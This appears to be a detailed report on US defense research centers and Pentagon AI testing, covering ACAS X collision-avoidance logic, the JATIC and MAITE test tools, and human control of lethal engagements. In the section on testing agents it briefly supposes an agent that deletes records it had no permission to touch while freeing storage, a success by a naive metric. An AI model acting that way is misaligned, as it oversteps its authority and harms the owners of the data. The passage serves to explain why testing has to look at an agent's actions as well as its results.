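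Defenders have less time than before to respond to newly disclosed flaws. Among flaws that attackers exploited, the median time from disclosure to the first confirmed attack fell from 120 days to 80 in the first half of 2026, and about 23 percent were exploited on or before the day of disclosure. The volume of reports is also straining the people who process them. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported that the response team at CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, was handling 360 to 400 cases at a time. AI flaws that take months to fix, or that nobody can fix, will add to that load.

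SEI published a broader research agenda on September 21, 2026. *SEI Defines Framework for National Security Cyber Research* (SEI, 2026) presents it against the background of new AI tools and hostile governments' access to critical infrastructure. The framework identifies priorities for cybersecurity research to support national security missions. Government offices will still decide which research to order.

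## What AI does Lincoln Laboratory build for the Air Force and other sponsors?

Lincoln Laboratory mostly builds systems itself, while IDA and SEI mostly advise the Pentagon on how to test, build and repair AI systems. A study center's project usually ends with a report, which officials then decide whether to follow, while a laboratory's project often ends with a prototype that engineers can try out at a test range.

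MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *2025 Impact Report* (2026) lists prototyping, evaluation and technology transfer (handing a design to someone who can produce or use it) among the laboratory's main activities. MIT runs the laboratory on a "no-loss, no-gain basis" under an Air Force contract. An FFRDC may not compete with private firms, so a company usually has to turn a successful prototype into a product, which can take decades. The laboratory also writes software that others use for testing, such as MAITE, a library for evaluating AI models.

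### The AI Accelerator

Much of the laboratory's public AI research for the Air Force goes through the Department of the Air Force–MIT AI Accelerator. The two institutions founded the program at MIT in 2019, and it draws on both campus and laboratory staff. AIwire's *Air Force, MIT Collaborate on AI Research* (2019) reported that the Air Force planned to spend about $15 million a year on it and to send 11 of its own people at first. That budget is about 2 percent of Lincoln Laboratory's defense funding in fiscal 2021, so the program is a small and unusually visible part of the work the Air Force pays MIT to do.

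The program began with ten projects covering 15 lines of research. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Airmen and Guardians are Accelerating AI From the Campus of MIT* (2021) reported that the Air Force and MIT chose the projects together, instead of the department advertising topics and waiting for proposals as it normally does. Air Force personnel work on every research team and serve as liaisons to the offices that might use the results, according to the DAF AI Accelerator. The program has since launched more than 20 projects, and in 2024 the partners renewed it for another five years.

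One current project, HiFlight, aims to predict the flow of air around very fast vehicles. Accurate simulations are too slow to help steer a vehicle in flight, and a model that has only learned from data may fail outside the conditions in that data. The researchers therefore train the model with a penalty for predictions that violate physical laws. Another project, MultiFM, combines radar, optical, infrared and laser images with text to help intelligence analysts interpret a scene. The DAF-MIT AI Accelerator acknowledges that current models of this kind may fall short when a task requires accuracy and a numerical estimate of uncertainty. The Accelerator's descriptions of both projects give aims but no results.

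### Two public challenges

The program also publishes challenge problems, each with open data and a scoring rule, so that outsiders can try to solve them. *Advancing AI Challenges for the United States Department of the Air Force* (Prothmann, Gadepally and colleagues, 2025) describes seven of these, including one to detect tornadoes in weather radar data and a student contest to find a target in a virtual copy of an MIT building.

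One challenge is to recover a radio signal when another transmitter is using the same frequency. The data include recordings of four kinds of interference whose exact structure even the organizers do not know. One measure of success is the bit error rate, the share of transmitted ones and zeros that the receiver gets wrong. In a test where the interference and noise were about 63 times as powerful as the signal, the organizers' neural network got about one bit in 1,000 wrong, while a standard statistical filter got more than one in ten wrong. The test used only one kind of signal and one kind of interference, a 5G waveform that the team recorded through a cable.

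In another challenge, competitors had to detect when a satellite in a high, fixed orbit changed its behavior, for example by starting to drift, and to identify its type of propulsion. The data were 2,402 six-month satellite tracks. The organizers scored entries with the F2 measure, 5PR/(4P + R), where P is the share of reported events that are real and R is the share of real events that the program reports. F2 penalizes misses more than false alarms. A program that catches 90 percent of events, with 60 percent of its reports correct, scores 0.82, but swapping the two percentages lowers the score to 0.64.

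Of 126 registered teams, 35 submitted solutions. The winner scored 0.95 on the public test but 0.81 on the private one. The mix of data probably explains much of the drop. The dataset had 2,000 simulated tracks and 402 from real satellites. The private test contained 372 of the real tracks, which left 30 among the 1,900 tracks that competitors could train and practice on. Prothmann and colleagues also say it is difficult to move from simulated data to noisier real data.

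### The computers behind the research

Lincoln Laboratory's supercomputing center is in Holyoke, Massachusetts. *Lincoln Lab Unveils the Most Powerful AI Supercomputer at any US University* (Foy, 2025) announced the center's newest system, TX-GAIN, in October 2025. TX-GAIN has more than 600 NVIDIA graphics processors and a peak speed of two quintillion operations per second.

Researchers use the laboratory's TX-GAIN computing cluster to evaluate radar signatures, fill gaps in weather data, find anomalies in network traffic, and model how proteins interact, which matters for defense against biological weapons. The AI Accelerator also uses the cluster. The laboratory says that one of the program's applications, scheduling global Air Force flights, is already in use, but it doesn't say how much time or fuel this saves. AI companies train their largest models on clusters more than a hundred times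 the size of TX-GAIN, so the laboratory is better placed to adapt and study such models than to train its own.

The center's machines have also simulated billions of encounters between aircraft, for a system that may eventually fly on every airliner.

### How ACAS X chooses a command

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X, or ACAS X, warns pilots about nearby aircraft and, if a collision looks likely, commands them to climb, descend or hold a certain vertical speed. Lincoln Laboratory developed its logic for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator. ACAS X is the laboratory's best public example of automated decisions that lives depend on, although it does not have to identify military targets.

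ACAS X is meant to replace the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large airliners now carry worldwide. TCAS projects both aircraft's paths in straight lines, then uses many handwritten rules to pick a command. It assumes the pilot will respond after five seconds, but pilots don't always do so. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing 71 people, after one pilot obeyed an air traffic controller instead of TCAS. Reversing the command to the other aircraft would have prevented the collision, but TCAS's rules did not allow it. Engineers later added a rule for that situation, but *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) argues that making the logic robust in general required a different design.

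Their design treats the problem as a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a series of choices under uncertainty. It consists of:

- states, here the positions and speeds of the two aircraft;
- actions, here the possible commands, including no command;
- the probability of reaching each next state from the present state after each action;
- costs, which are large for a near collision and small for a command, with extra costs for reversing or strengthening one.

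"Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, and not on how the aircraft got there. The best action is the one with the lowest expected total cost. If Vₖ(s) is that cost in state s with k seconds left before a possible collision, then

Vₖ(s) = minₐ [ C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × Vₖ₋₁(s′) ].

C(s, a) is the immediate cost of taking action a in state s, and the sum adds the cost of every possible next state s′, weighted by its probability P. At k = 0 the costs are known, because the aircraft have either nearly collided or missed each other. A computer starts there and works backward one second at a time.

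An invented example shows why the order matters. Suppose the penalty is 1,000 points for a near collision and 10 for a command, and the system can issue a command now or one second from now. If the other aircraft is still close in a second, staying silent carries a 5 percent risk of a near collision, an expected penalty of 50 points. Issuing a command reduces the risk to 1 percent, so the expected penalty is 20 points, including 10 for the command. If the other aircraft has moved away, the expected penalty for staying silent is only 1 point. The best choice a second from now is therefore a command in the first case, at 20 points, and silence in the second, at 1 point.

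At present, there is a 30 percent chance that the other aircraft will stay close. Waiting therefore has an expected penalty of 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 1, or 6.7 points. An immediate command has a penalty of 12 points, 10 for the command and 2 for the remaining risk of 0.2 percent. Waiting is better because the system will probably never need to disturb the pilot. But if this were the only chance to issue a command, not issuing it would have an expected penalty of 15.7 points, and the system should issue it immediately.

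ACAS X behaves in a similar way when two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude. It may briefly delay a command until it is clearer which aircraft will end up higher. This surprised many people who had worked for years on TCAS, whose rules include no such delay.

The full problem has up to 10 million states, with more possible flight paths through them than there are particles in the universe. Working backward avoids listing those paths, so in 2012 an ordinary desktop computer could solve the problem in about ten minutes, producing a table of about 300 megabytes. In flight, the system estimates every second which states the aircraft might be in, allowing for sensor errors, and uses the table to choose a command.

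To make these tables, engineers supply the probabilities and costs, and a computer calculates the best commands. The Air Current, an aviation news service, describes the tables as the product of machine learning, though "planning" would be more precise. ACAS X does not learn in flight, and its table stays fixed until someone installs a new one, so regulators can approve the same table that the aircraft will use.

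### Measuring safety without waiting for collisions

Flight testing alone could not establish that ACAS X is safe. Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, estimated that jet airliners have about one midair collision every 100 million flight hours. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a new system is at least that safe would take about 300 million flight hours without a collision, or more than 34,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft.

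The ACAS X team instead used four sources of test encounters. It replayed radar recordings of more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS issued an alert. It generated artificial encounters from a statistical model of US airspace, built by the laboratory from a large amount of radar data. Other models simulated particular procedures, such as landings on parallel runways, with and without mistakes by pilots or controllers. Finally, stress tests covered rare encounters that are especially hard to resolve.

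The main safety measure was the risk ratio, the probability of a near midair collision with the system divided by the probability without it. The 2012 results were as follows.

| Measure | TCAS | ACAS X |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 0.0896 | 0.0480 |
| Alerts when aircraft meant to pass 500 feet apart vertically | 42,079 | 18,598 |
| Alerts when aircraft meant to pass 1,000 feet apart vertically | 2,023 | 444 |
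| Alerts during parallel approaches | 7,580 | 10,363 |

TCAS removed about 91 percent of the risk in these simulations. ACAS X removed about 95 percent, which is a 46 percent cut in the risk that remained with TCAS. (Kochenderfer and colleagues give this cut as 47 percent in one place and 54 percent in another, but 54 percent is roughly the share of TCAS's remaining risk that ACAS X did not remove.) They also report a 40 percent fall in the overall alert rate.

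The parallel approaches were the exception. Two aircraft landing side by side are close together but in little danger unless someone makes a mistake, so the engineers had left these approaches out of the model that produced the table. The computer therefore found the best commands for airspace without them, and the optimized system issued over a third more alerts during parallel approaches than the old rules did.

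### How many needless alerts is a collision worth?

Improving the logic reduced both collisions and alerts, but the designers still had to trade one off against the other. Raising the penalty the calculation assigns to issuing a command means fewer interruptions for pilots but a somewhat greater risk of collision. No formula gives the right penalty, so a team of experts reviewed the simulated encounters and adjusted the logic over six rounds.

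According to The Air Current, ACAS X on airplanes reduces needless alerts by 65 percent and collision risk by 20 percent compared with TCAS. The designers may have traded some of the safety gain for fewer alerts after the 2012 results, but these figures may also come from different encounters or a newer version of TCAS.

Needless alerts can make flying less safe because pilots may stop trusting the system. The FAA reported in 2025 that pilots comply with only 65 percent of TCAS commands to climb and 70 percent of those to descend. If better alerts raised compliance with climb commands from 65 to 80 percent, the share that pilots ignore would fall from 35 to 20 percent. That is a drop of 43 percent, close to the whole reduction in risk from the new logic in 2012. Studies indicate that pilots respond more often when there are fewer false alarms, but how much ACAS X will raise compliance is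 unknown.

### Where the standard stands

Lincoln Laboratory described an early version of the method for the FAA in *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, January 2010). The FAA approved a standard for ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, in 2020 and stopped accepting applications to certify new TCAS systems in 2022. But by March 2026 it had not certified any commercial ACAS X unit for airplanes with pilots on board.

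Existing rules would require ACAS Xa only on entirely new aircraft types. For that reason, a product manager at ACSS, which makes TCAS equipment, said airlines would not start using it until 2035 to 2040, according to AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026). If so, a successful prototype will have taken at least 25 years to reach airliners.

Other versions may arrive sooner. An FAA (2026) status report lists an order signed in February 2026 that covers ACAS Xu, the version for large drones. The industry had published the underlying standard more than five years earlier. ACSS hopes to certify its product in 2027. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-354* (2026) invited comments until early May on a draft standard for ACAS Xr, the version for helicopters.

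Pressure to adopt ACAS X faster grew out of a January 2025 collision between an Army helicopter and an airliner near Washington that killed 67 people. In February 2026 the NTSB (2026), the federal board that investigates such accidents, asked the FAA to require ACAS X on new and existing aircraft that must now carry TCAS, and on helicopters in the busiest airspace once the helicopter standard is ready. The House passed a bill that would make airlines replace TCAS with ACAS Xa, according to a summary by the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2026). In June the House and Senate were still trying to reconcile it with a Senate bill that calls only for a plan.

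Installing today's ACAS Xa on the airliner would not have been enough, because the aircraft collided about 300 feet above the ground and ACAS Xa, like TCAS, gives no commands to climb or descend below about 1,000 feet. Its designers kept that limit so that crews could move easily between the two systems. NASA researchers have since asked 12 pilots about lowering the limit to 500 feet on approach and 400 feet on departure (Rorie and Sadler, 2026, *Low Altitude RA Virtual Pilot Tabletop*). Changing it would require revising the standard, which could delay the rollout further.

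### Could a general-purpose model get the same assurance?

The case for ACAS X rests on a narrow task, a realistic model of the world, and billions of simulated encounters. ACAS X chooses from a short list of commands. Aircraft obey well-understood physics, and radar data show how people fly them. A computer can detect whether a simulated encounter ended in a near collision, so nobody has to grade the results by hand.

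The number of tests is the easiest of these to reproduce for a language model, since developers can run millions of prompts, but the results are harder to interpret. A risk ratio of 0.048 is informative because the simulated encounters occur about as often as they would in real airspace. A company can use records of past conversations to build similarly realistic tests for ordinary use of its chatbot. A headquarters about to use the same model for a new kind of planning has no such records, and no physical law limits what its staff may ask or what may follow from a bad answer.

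Scoring is another obstacle because a computer can check the answers to only some tasks, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests. It can't check an intelligence summary this way. Engineers can also look up what ACAS X would do in any state before they install its table, but a language model has no comparable table to inspect.

An AI Accelerator project aims to stop language models from inventing facts, leaking sensitive information and failing systematically on many inputs. The AI Accelerator calls these "fatal weaknesses" that will limit the Pentagon's use of the models.

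Giving a general-purpose model a narrow job can bring testers closer to the assurance they have with ACAS X. Suppose an air base uses a model only to sort maintenance reports into 12 categories. Testers can draw a random sample of real reports, have mechanics label them, and estimate the model's error rate with ordinary statistics. They would have to repeat the test when the base gets a new type of aircraft, because the reports would change and the model might do worse on them, just as the satellite programs did worse on real tracks than on simulated ones.

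Narrowing a system's job helps less against an enemy. Two pilots on a collision course both want to miss each other, and the probabilities in ACAS X reflect that. An enemy looks for whatever fools a drone's detector, so even a very accurate simulation of last year's battlefield may be a poor guide to the detector's error rate this year.

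## What have the centers done for the Pentagon's AI office?

Lincoln Laboratory's software for making testing tools from different makers work together is the clearest public example of the four centers' work for the Pentagon's AI office. CNA has also written studies for the office. IDA and SEI work on many of the same problems, but it is harder to tell how much of their work the office ordered or used.

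### From the JAIC to the Super Intelligence Office

The Pentagon set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) in 2018 under its chief information officer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), the JAIC had to coordinate AI projects that cost more than $15 million a year. It also ran some large efforts of its own, such as one to predict when equipment would need maintenance.

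In December 2021 the deputy secretary of defense ordered the JAIC to merge with three other offices, which handled data, analytics and digital services, to form the CDAO. The new office reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when a later deputy secretary moved it down a level to report to the under secretary for research and engineering. CDAO (2025) said the move would speed up the department's adoption of AI. The Congressional Research Service calls it "an effective demotion" and quotes the JAIC's first director, Jack Shanahan, who thought the move signaled to the force that AI was not a priority.

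The under secretary's office is also the primary sponsor of Lincoln Laboratory and SEI, and it oversees developmental testing. That should make it easier to get new test methods from a laboratory to the people who run tests. But the under secretary is now responsible for both adopting AI quickly and finding its faults early, and those goals can conflict.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence," according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office on November 13 and moved its website to SI.mil. The office's mission is to enable an "SI-First" military, according to the official announcement carried in Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

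Vincent (2026) points out in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the new name does not mean the technology has reached a new level or change existing laws. The new website gives less information than the old one, and its leadership page lists only two people. In November, Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was running the Maven Smart System, the department's main AI software for command and intelligence.

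### Four frameworks for testing

In May 2024, CDAO (2024) announced four frameworks for testing AI, each covering a different part of the job. For a drone that looks for vehicles, they would work roughly like this:

- Model testing covers the AI model and its data. Testers might measure how many vehicles the detector misses in poor light.
- Systems integration testing covers the model's connections to everything around it. A good detector is of little use if its alerts reach the map display too late.
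- Human-systems integration testing covers the operator's trust, mental workload and understanding of the system.
- Operational testing covers a realistic mission against a realistic enemy.

Suppose the detector finds 95 percent of vehicles, 95 percent of its alerts arrive in time, and the operator responds correctly to 85 percent of the timely alerts. The unit responds correctly to about 77 percent of vehicles. Improving the detector to 99 percent would raise this to 80 percent, while improving the operator's rate of correct responses to 95 percent would raise it to 86 percent. A team that tested only the detector would probably spend its money improving it.

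The announcement does not credit any of the four centers. IDA's 2020 roadmap had already covered many of the same topics, including calibrated trust and enemies who look for weaknesses. But these ideas were common among testers, so the office may have got them elsewhere.

The office wrote the frameworks for testers without AI expertise. In CDAO's slides *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024), it said it wanted them to reach an "~80-90% solution." It planned to add guidebooks and sample code for particular uses. The Department of Defense's guidebook for developmental testers, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), also has a section on the frameworks.

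The slides also include lessons from the office's own test work. A team will almost certainly split its data between training and testing badly the first time, so it should save some data for later. The metrics it starts with will be the wrong ones. The office also found that generative AI made it even more important to test the person and the system as a unit, and the Hanabi experiments at Lincoln Laboratory suggest the same.

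### A shared set of test tools

The office surveyed AI programs about testing and found that they were paying for their own tools but wanted the department to provide common ones. It responded with the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a collection of software libraries written in Python. Bennet (2022) reported in *DOD Office Launches Software Prototype Challenge for AI Test and Evaluation* that the office asked companies for prototypes in November 2022.

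As of February 2024, JATIC covered only the first of the four kinds of testing, that of the model itself. It started with models that classify images or find objects in them. The office chose this scope because many programs could use the same model tests, whereas later stages require knowledge of a particular system and mission.

The CDAO slides list 11 tools. IBM's tool generates attacks on a model and tries out defenses. One from the contractor MORSE Corp checks human-made labels on test images for mistakes, and another turns test results into PowerPoint slides. The office offered organizations without a machine-learning test platform a ready-made one called RAVEN, which schedules tests and tracks models and results.

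Six companies made nine of the tools, and MIT made the other two. One of MIT's is the rAI Toolbox, Lincoln Laboratory's responsible AI toolbox, which digitally alters data to test how the changes affect a model's performance. The other, then called the "jatic toolbox," supplied common definitions so the other tools could work together. It was almost certainly an early version of MAITE, which Lincoln Laboratory now publishes for the same purpose.

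That job suits an FFRDC because a company that wrote the common definitions could favor its own products, and its competitors might refuse to use the definitions.

### How MAITE connects the tools

Two models that detect trucks can report their results in different formats. One might give the corners of a box around each truck, while the other gives the box's center, width and height. To test both on the same pictures, a tester has to write code that converts between the formats. With ten models and eight datasets, each in its own format, a tester might need a separate converter for each of the 80 pairs. If everyone adopts one common format, 18 converters are enough, one for each model and each dataset.

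MAITE defines this common format for five kinds of component:

- A dataset supplies individual examples, each with an input, the correct answer (the "target") and some background information.
- A data loader delivers those examples in batches.
- An augmentation takes a batch, changes it and returns it.
- A model takes a batch of inputs and returns its predictions.
- A metric compares the predictions with the correct answers.

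The definitions are Python "protocols," which list the functions a component must have and the types of data that go in and out. A company's detector qualifies if it has the right functions with the right types, even if it isn't built on Lincoln Laboratory's code. A program called a static type checker can confirm this before anyone runs a test, so engineers should be able to spot an incompatible part while they are still writing the code.

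The type checker can't confirm that the values have the right meaning. If a detector returns a box's center and size where the metric expects two corners, the checker accepts the values because both formats consist of four numbers. MAITE's documentation explains what the values should mean, but engineers have to make sure that their components comply.

MAITE also doesn't standardize the whole test. Its developers want tests to be easy to repeat and audit, but they acknowledge that there is no standard way yet to assemble the components, so there is no central record of what a team ran. Two teams could test the same detector on the same pictures and report different scores because they chose different settings.

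### Testing a detector in haze

Suppose testers have clear pictures from a drone, with every vehicle labeled, and want to know how well the drone's detector would work in haze. They run the detector on the clear pictures and score it. They then insert an augmentation that adds haze to the pictures, change nothing else, and score the detector again. The labels remain correct because the vehicles haven't moved.

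A common formula for the brightness of a hazy pixel is

I = J × t + A × (1 − t), where t = e^(−βd).

J is the pixel's brightness in clear air, A is the brightness of the haze, d is the distance to the object, β is the density of the haze, and t is the share of the object's light that gets through. For example, on a scale from 0 to 1, a dark truck might have a brightness of 0.2, the road around it 0.5, and the haze 0.9. If half the light gets through, the truck's brightness becomes 0.55 and the road's 0.70, so the contrast between them falls from 0.30 to 0.15. At twice the distance, only a quarter of the light gets through and the contrast is 0.075. An augmentation that spread the same gray over the whole picture would not reduce contrast with distance, and could make distant trucks too easy to find.

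Testers usually score a detector by its average precision. The detector draws boxes around what it identifies as vehicles and gives each box a confidence score. A box counts as correct if it overlaps a labeled vehicle closely enough. Testers rank the boxes from highest to lowest confidence. At each correct box, they calculate precision, the share of boxes so far that are correct. They add up these values and divide by the number of labeled vehicles, so a missed vehicle contributes zero.

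Here is an invented test with five vehicles. A real one would need hundreds or thousands.

| Rank of box | Clear pictures | Precision at correct box | Hazy pictures | Precision at correct box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 1.00 | Correct | 1.00 |
| 2 | Correct | 1.00 | False alarm | |
| 3 | Correct | 1.00 | Correct | 0.67 |
| 4 | False alarm | | False alarm | |
| 5 | Correct | 0.80 | False alarm | |
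| 6 | No box | | Correct | 0.50 |
| Average precision | | 0.76 | | 0.43 |

The detector's average precision is 0.33 lower with simulated haze. The haze must have caused the drop, because the pictures, labels and detector are the same in both runs. Testers can repeat the test with denser haze to find out how much makes the detector too poor to use, which would help a commander decide whether to fly on a given day.

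The result depends on how realistic the simulated haze is. Real haze may come with low sun or a wet lens, so testers should compare some of the simulated pictures with real ones. The Natural Robustness Toolkit, a JATIC tool made by the software company Kitware, is meant to make such simulations more realistic by modeling the camera. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* describes the aims of the JATIC program.

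Average precision can also miss a practical problem, because it depends only on how the detector ranks its boxes by confidence. A drone usually shows its operator only the boxes above a fixed confidence level. If haze lowered every confidence score by the same amount, the ranking and the average precision would stay the same, but the operator might see hardly any alerts. Testers should therefore also report how many vehicles the detector finds, and how many false alarms it raises, at the confidence level the unit will use.

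### Why language models and agents need other tests

The same arrangement can work for a language model that only sorts maintenance reports, but when a model writes summaries, there is no single correct summary for a metric to compare with its output.

Altering the inputs is also harder. Adding haze to a picture of a truck doesn't change the correct label, but a small change in a prompt's wording can change the correct answer. For example, "list the trucks near the bridge" and "list the trucks on the bridge" are different requests. Someone would have to check that each altered prompt still had the same answer, or a tester might count a correct response as a failure.

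An agent, meaning a model that carries out a task in several steps, is harder to test because what it sees at each step depends on what it has already done. A fixed dataset therefore can't supply the right inputs after the first step. Testers need a simulated environment that responds to the agent, and must score its actions as well as the final result. An agent told to free up storage might delete records that it had no permission to touch, and a metric that checked only the free space would count that as a success.

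Some of these failures may appear only after a system enters service. CDAO was already asking in *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (2022) how to monitor fielded systems continuously, because software updates, changing data and enemies would all affect their performance. JATIC's original tools were built for a much simpler task, in which a model receives an image and outputs an answer.

### What CNA, IDA and SEI have contributed

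CNA has the clearest record of studies for the office, since it wrote reports on Russian and Chinese military AI for the JAIC. The reports helped the office understand other countries' programs but did not cover how to test American ones.

IDA's roadmap describes the JAIC's failed attempt to get acquisition programs to report whether they used AI. This shows that IDA's researchers knew something about the office's work, but not that the office paid for the roadmap or followed it.

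SEI developed its best-known AI projects with government partners other than the AI office. It worked with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence on the AI engineering initiative, the Army's AI center on MLTE, and the under secretary for research and engineering on the center for calibrated trust. The AI office has reported to that under secretary since 2025, so it may now have easier access to the trust center's work.

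The centers have probably done more for the office than outsiders can see. The office let anyone with an FFRDC email address join the site where it shared the JATIC tools, so researchers at all four centers could have tried them and suggested changes without publishing anything. There also appears to be no public list of the studies the office has ordered from the centers, what they cost, or what it did with them. Lincoln Laboratory's contribution is much easier to see because the lab released its software openly, so it may look larger than the others'.

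### What the inspector general found

The office also had trouble establishing its own authority. The Pentagon's inspector general examined the office's strategy and policy work in *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024). The deputy secretary had ordered a charter for the office by June 1, 2022, but two years after that deadline, both the charter and the instruction meant to accompany it were still drafts.

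Officials blamed the amount of coordination the charter needed and a shortage of policy staff in another office. They also told the inspector general that the lack of policy had caused confusion about what the CDAO was responsible for. Even good advice from the centers on testing has little effect if the CDAO can't tell other programs to follow it. The CDAO's Responsible AI Toolkit, which is separate from Lincoln Laboratory's similarly named toolbox, was voluntary.

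The inspector general recommended finishing an overdue plan for carrying out the Pentagon's 2023 AI strategy and issuing the charter and the instruction. The office produced an approved plan before the evaluation came out in November 2024, but the second recommendation was still open then.

The inspector general originally planned to evaluate the AI products that the office bought and developed as well, but dropped that part to concentrate on the missing policies. The evaluation is therefore good evidence that the office's role was unclear, but it doesn't show whether JATIC or the test frameworks were any good.

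### The assessment framework that Congress ordered

In December 2025, Congress gave the office a firmer role in section 1533 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, provides the text as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025). The law requires a team led by the head of the office to write a standard framework for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses. The framework must include performance standards, test procedures, security requirements and rules for documenting how a model was developed. The team must also decide how thorough an assessment should be, based on the risk of each use.

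The law sets four deadlines:

| Deadline | Required step |
|---|---|
| June 1, 2026 | Set up the team |
| January 1, 2027 | Name the organizations that will lead on particular uses of AI |
| June 1, 2027 | Finish the framework |
| January 1, 2028 | Assess all major AI systems with it |

The first deadline has passed, and the second is less than a month away. The Pentagon must brief the congressional defense committees within 30 days of completing each step, but the section does not require it to publish anything, so the public may not learn promptly whether it is on schedule. The last step looks the hardest, because if the team takes until June 2027 to finish the framework, the Pentagon will have seven months to apply it to every major system.

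The law puts the under secretary who sponsors Lincoln Laboratory and SEI on the team, but it does not reserve a place for any FFRDC. The team could still use much of what the centers have already produced. For instance, MAITE could help standardize tests of image models, and SEI's negotiation cards could record what each system is supposed to do.

How much the assessments cover will depend on the law's definition of a "major" system, which must have at least 500 users a year and be part of, or materially affect, an information system whose compromise could do serious harm. A program that helps 40 officers plan air strikes would not qualify, however serious its mistakes might be, while a chatbot that thousands of staff use easily could. Directive 3000.09 might not cover the air strike program either, because a planning program is not a weapon.

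## Does a human decision at the trigger prevent mistaken attacks?

A person who approves each attack can stop some mistakes, but people also approve mistaken attacks. CNA documented many examples in its studies of US operations in Iraq and Afghanistan, and in 2018 it brought them into a diplomatic debate about autonomous weapons. Governments had by then discussed these weapons for four years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN arms treaty. About two dozen countries wanted to ban them in advance. Others wanted "meaningful" or "effective" human control, and some argued that a person must pull the trigger or activate the weapon for each attack.

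In *Redefining Human Control* (CNA, 2018), Larry Lewis argued that this focus on the trigger was too narrow. He wanted diplomats to aim for fewer unintended engagements rather than a particular procedure. People would exercise control throughout the targeting process, from planning an operation to firing, and good testing and policy would add protection.

### What goes wrong at the trigger

Civilians die in attacks mainly because they are near a valid target or because soldiers mistake them for fighters. According to CNA, such mistakes caused about half of the civilian casualties for which US forces were responsible in Afghanistan.

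In May 2011, soldiers at an observation post in Kunar Province saw people digging and moving rocks on the next ridge. The enemy had attacked the post every day for the past week. None of the people wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men, and one seemed to have a weapon slung over the shoulder. The commander approved an attack. The people were girls cutting grass for their animals with sickles, and they had taken off their headscarves to carry the grass. The attack killed one girl and wounded four others, aged between 6 and 17.

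The Kunar soldiers thought they were in immediate danger, but having more time does not always prevent a mistaken attack. In Uruzgan Province in 2010, the crew of a Predator drone watched a group of vehicles for about three and a half hours. Analysts studying the drone's video from elsewhere told the crew that children were present, but the crew did not pass this on to the troops on the ground, whom the analysts could not contact directly. Helicopters then attacked the vehicles, which were about 12 kilometers from the troops they supposedly threatened, and caused 23 civilian casualties.

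People also attack their own side by mistake. During major combat in Iraq in 2003, friendly fire caused 19 of 109 US casualties (17 percent). At Nasiriyah, A-10 aircraft attacked a company of Marines at least eight times over about 20 minutes, killing at least ten, after a unit on the ground said there were no friendly forces north of a bridge. In *AI Safety*, a report for the Navy, Lewis (2019) found that in friendly-fire incidents someone in the force usually knew the target was friendly, but the shooter didn't.

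These cases show that human approval is not enough to prevent mistaken attacks, but we can't tell from them how much it helps, because CNA studied attacks that went wrong and did not count those that someone called off. Suppose a force is about to attack 50 groups of civilians by mistake, and the people at the trigger recognize 40 of them in time. An investigator would find a human error in each of the ten remaining attacks, even though people had prevented the other 40.

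CNA's publications include examples of restraint. The helicopter crews in Uruzgan stopped firing when they saw people in brightly colored clothes, which Afghan women often wear. A later CNA study, *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021), cites a story from the former soldier Paul Scharre, whose squad in Afghanistan noticed a young girl scouting its position for the Taliban. The law would have allowed the soldiers to shoot her, but they decided it would be wrong.

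### One shootdown, step by step

On April 2, 2003, a US Patriot air defense battery in Iraq shot down a Navy F/A-18 that was returning from a bombing mission, killing the pilot. CNA uses this incident to show that many decisions come before the decision to fire.

1. **Planning.** Commanders moved the battery to the Karbala Gap to protect advancing troops from possible chemical attacks. They did not establish return corridors, which are set routes that help air defenders recognize aircraft on their way home.
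2. **Sharing information.** An early warning aircraft was tracking the F/A-18 and another Navy jet and had reported both as friendly. The Patriot system listed them as unknown and did not match its tracks to the other aircraft's. The operators had not been checking the available information, partly because their training did not emphasize it.
3. **Identification.** The Patriot system misclassified the leading jet as a ballistic missile that would land in the area it was defending.
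4. **Activation.** The operator ordered the firing units into "operate" mode without examining the track.
5. **Firing.** A few seconds later, the system engaged the jet automatically.

The crew also failed to notify a higher headquarters, which might have known more about what was in the air. People could have prevented the shootdown at any of these points. A rule that covered only the last step would not have fixed the earlier faults.

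CNA's reports differ on how the incident ended. In the March 2018 account, the operator activated the system and it then fired by itself. Lewis wrote in August 2018 and again in 2019 that the operator approved the engagement. If the March account is right, nobody decided to shoot at that particular aircraft, so the case is good evidence for earlier safeguards but poor evidence that a human decision at the trigger fails to prevent mistaken attacks.

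### Moving decisions earlier

CNA's best evidence for wider control comes from Afghanistan. The NATO-led force there issued new rules in 2005, 2007 and 2008 to reduce civilian casualties, but had little success. In May 2009 an incident at Bala Balouk killed at least 26 civilians, by US estimates. The force's new commander, General Stanley McChrystal, then made civilian protection a priority.

Planners began to look for risks to civilians before an operation and prepare alternatives. For example, they might put snipers in key positions in advance, so that troops under fire would be less likely to need artillery or an airstrike. Drones and other sensors spent more time recording the normal "pattern of life" in an area. Soldiers who know that villagers cut grass on a certain ridge every morning are less likely to mistake them for enemy fighters digging in.

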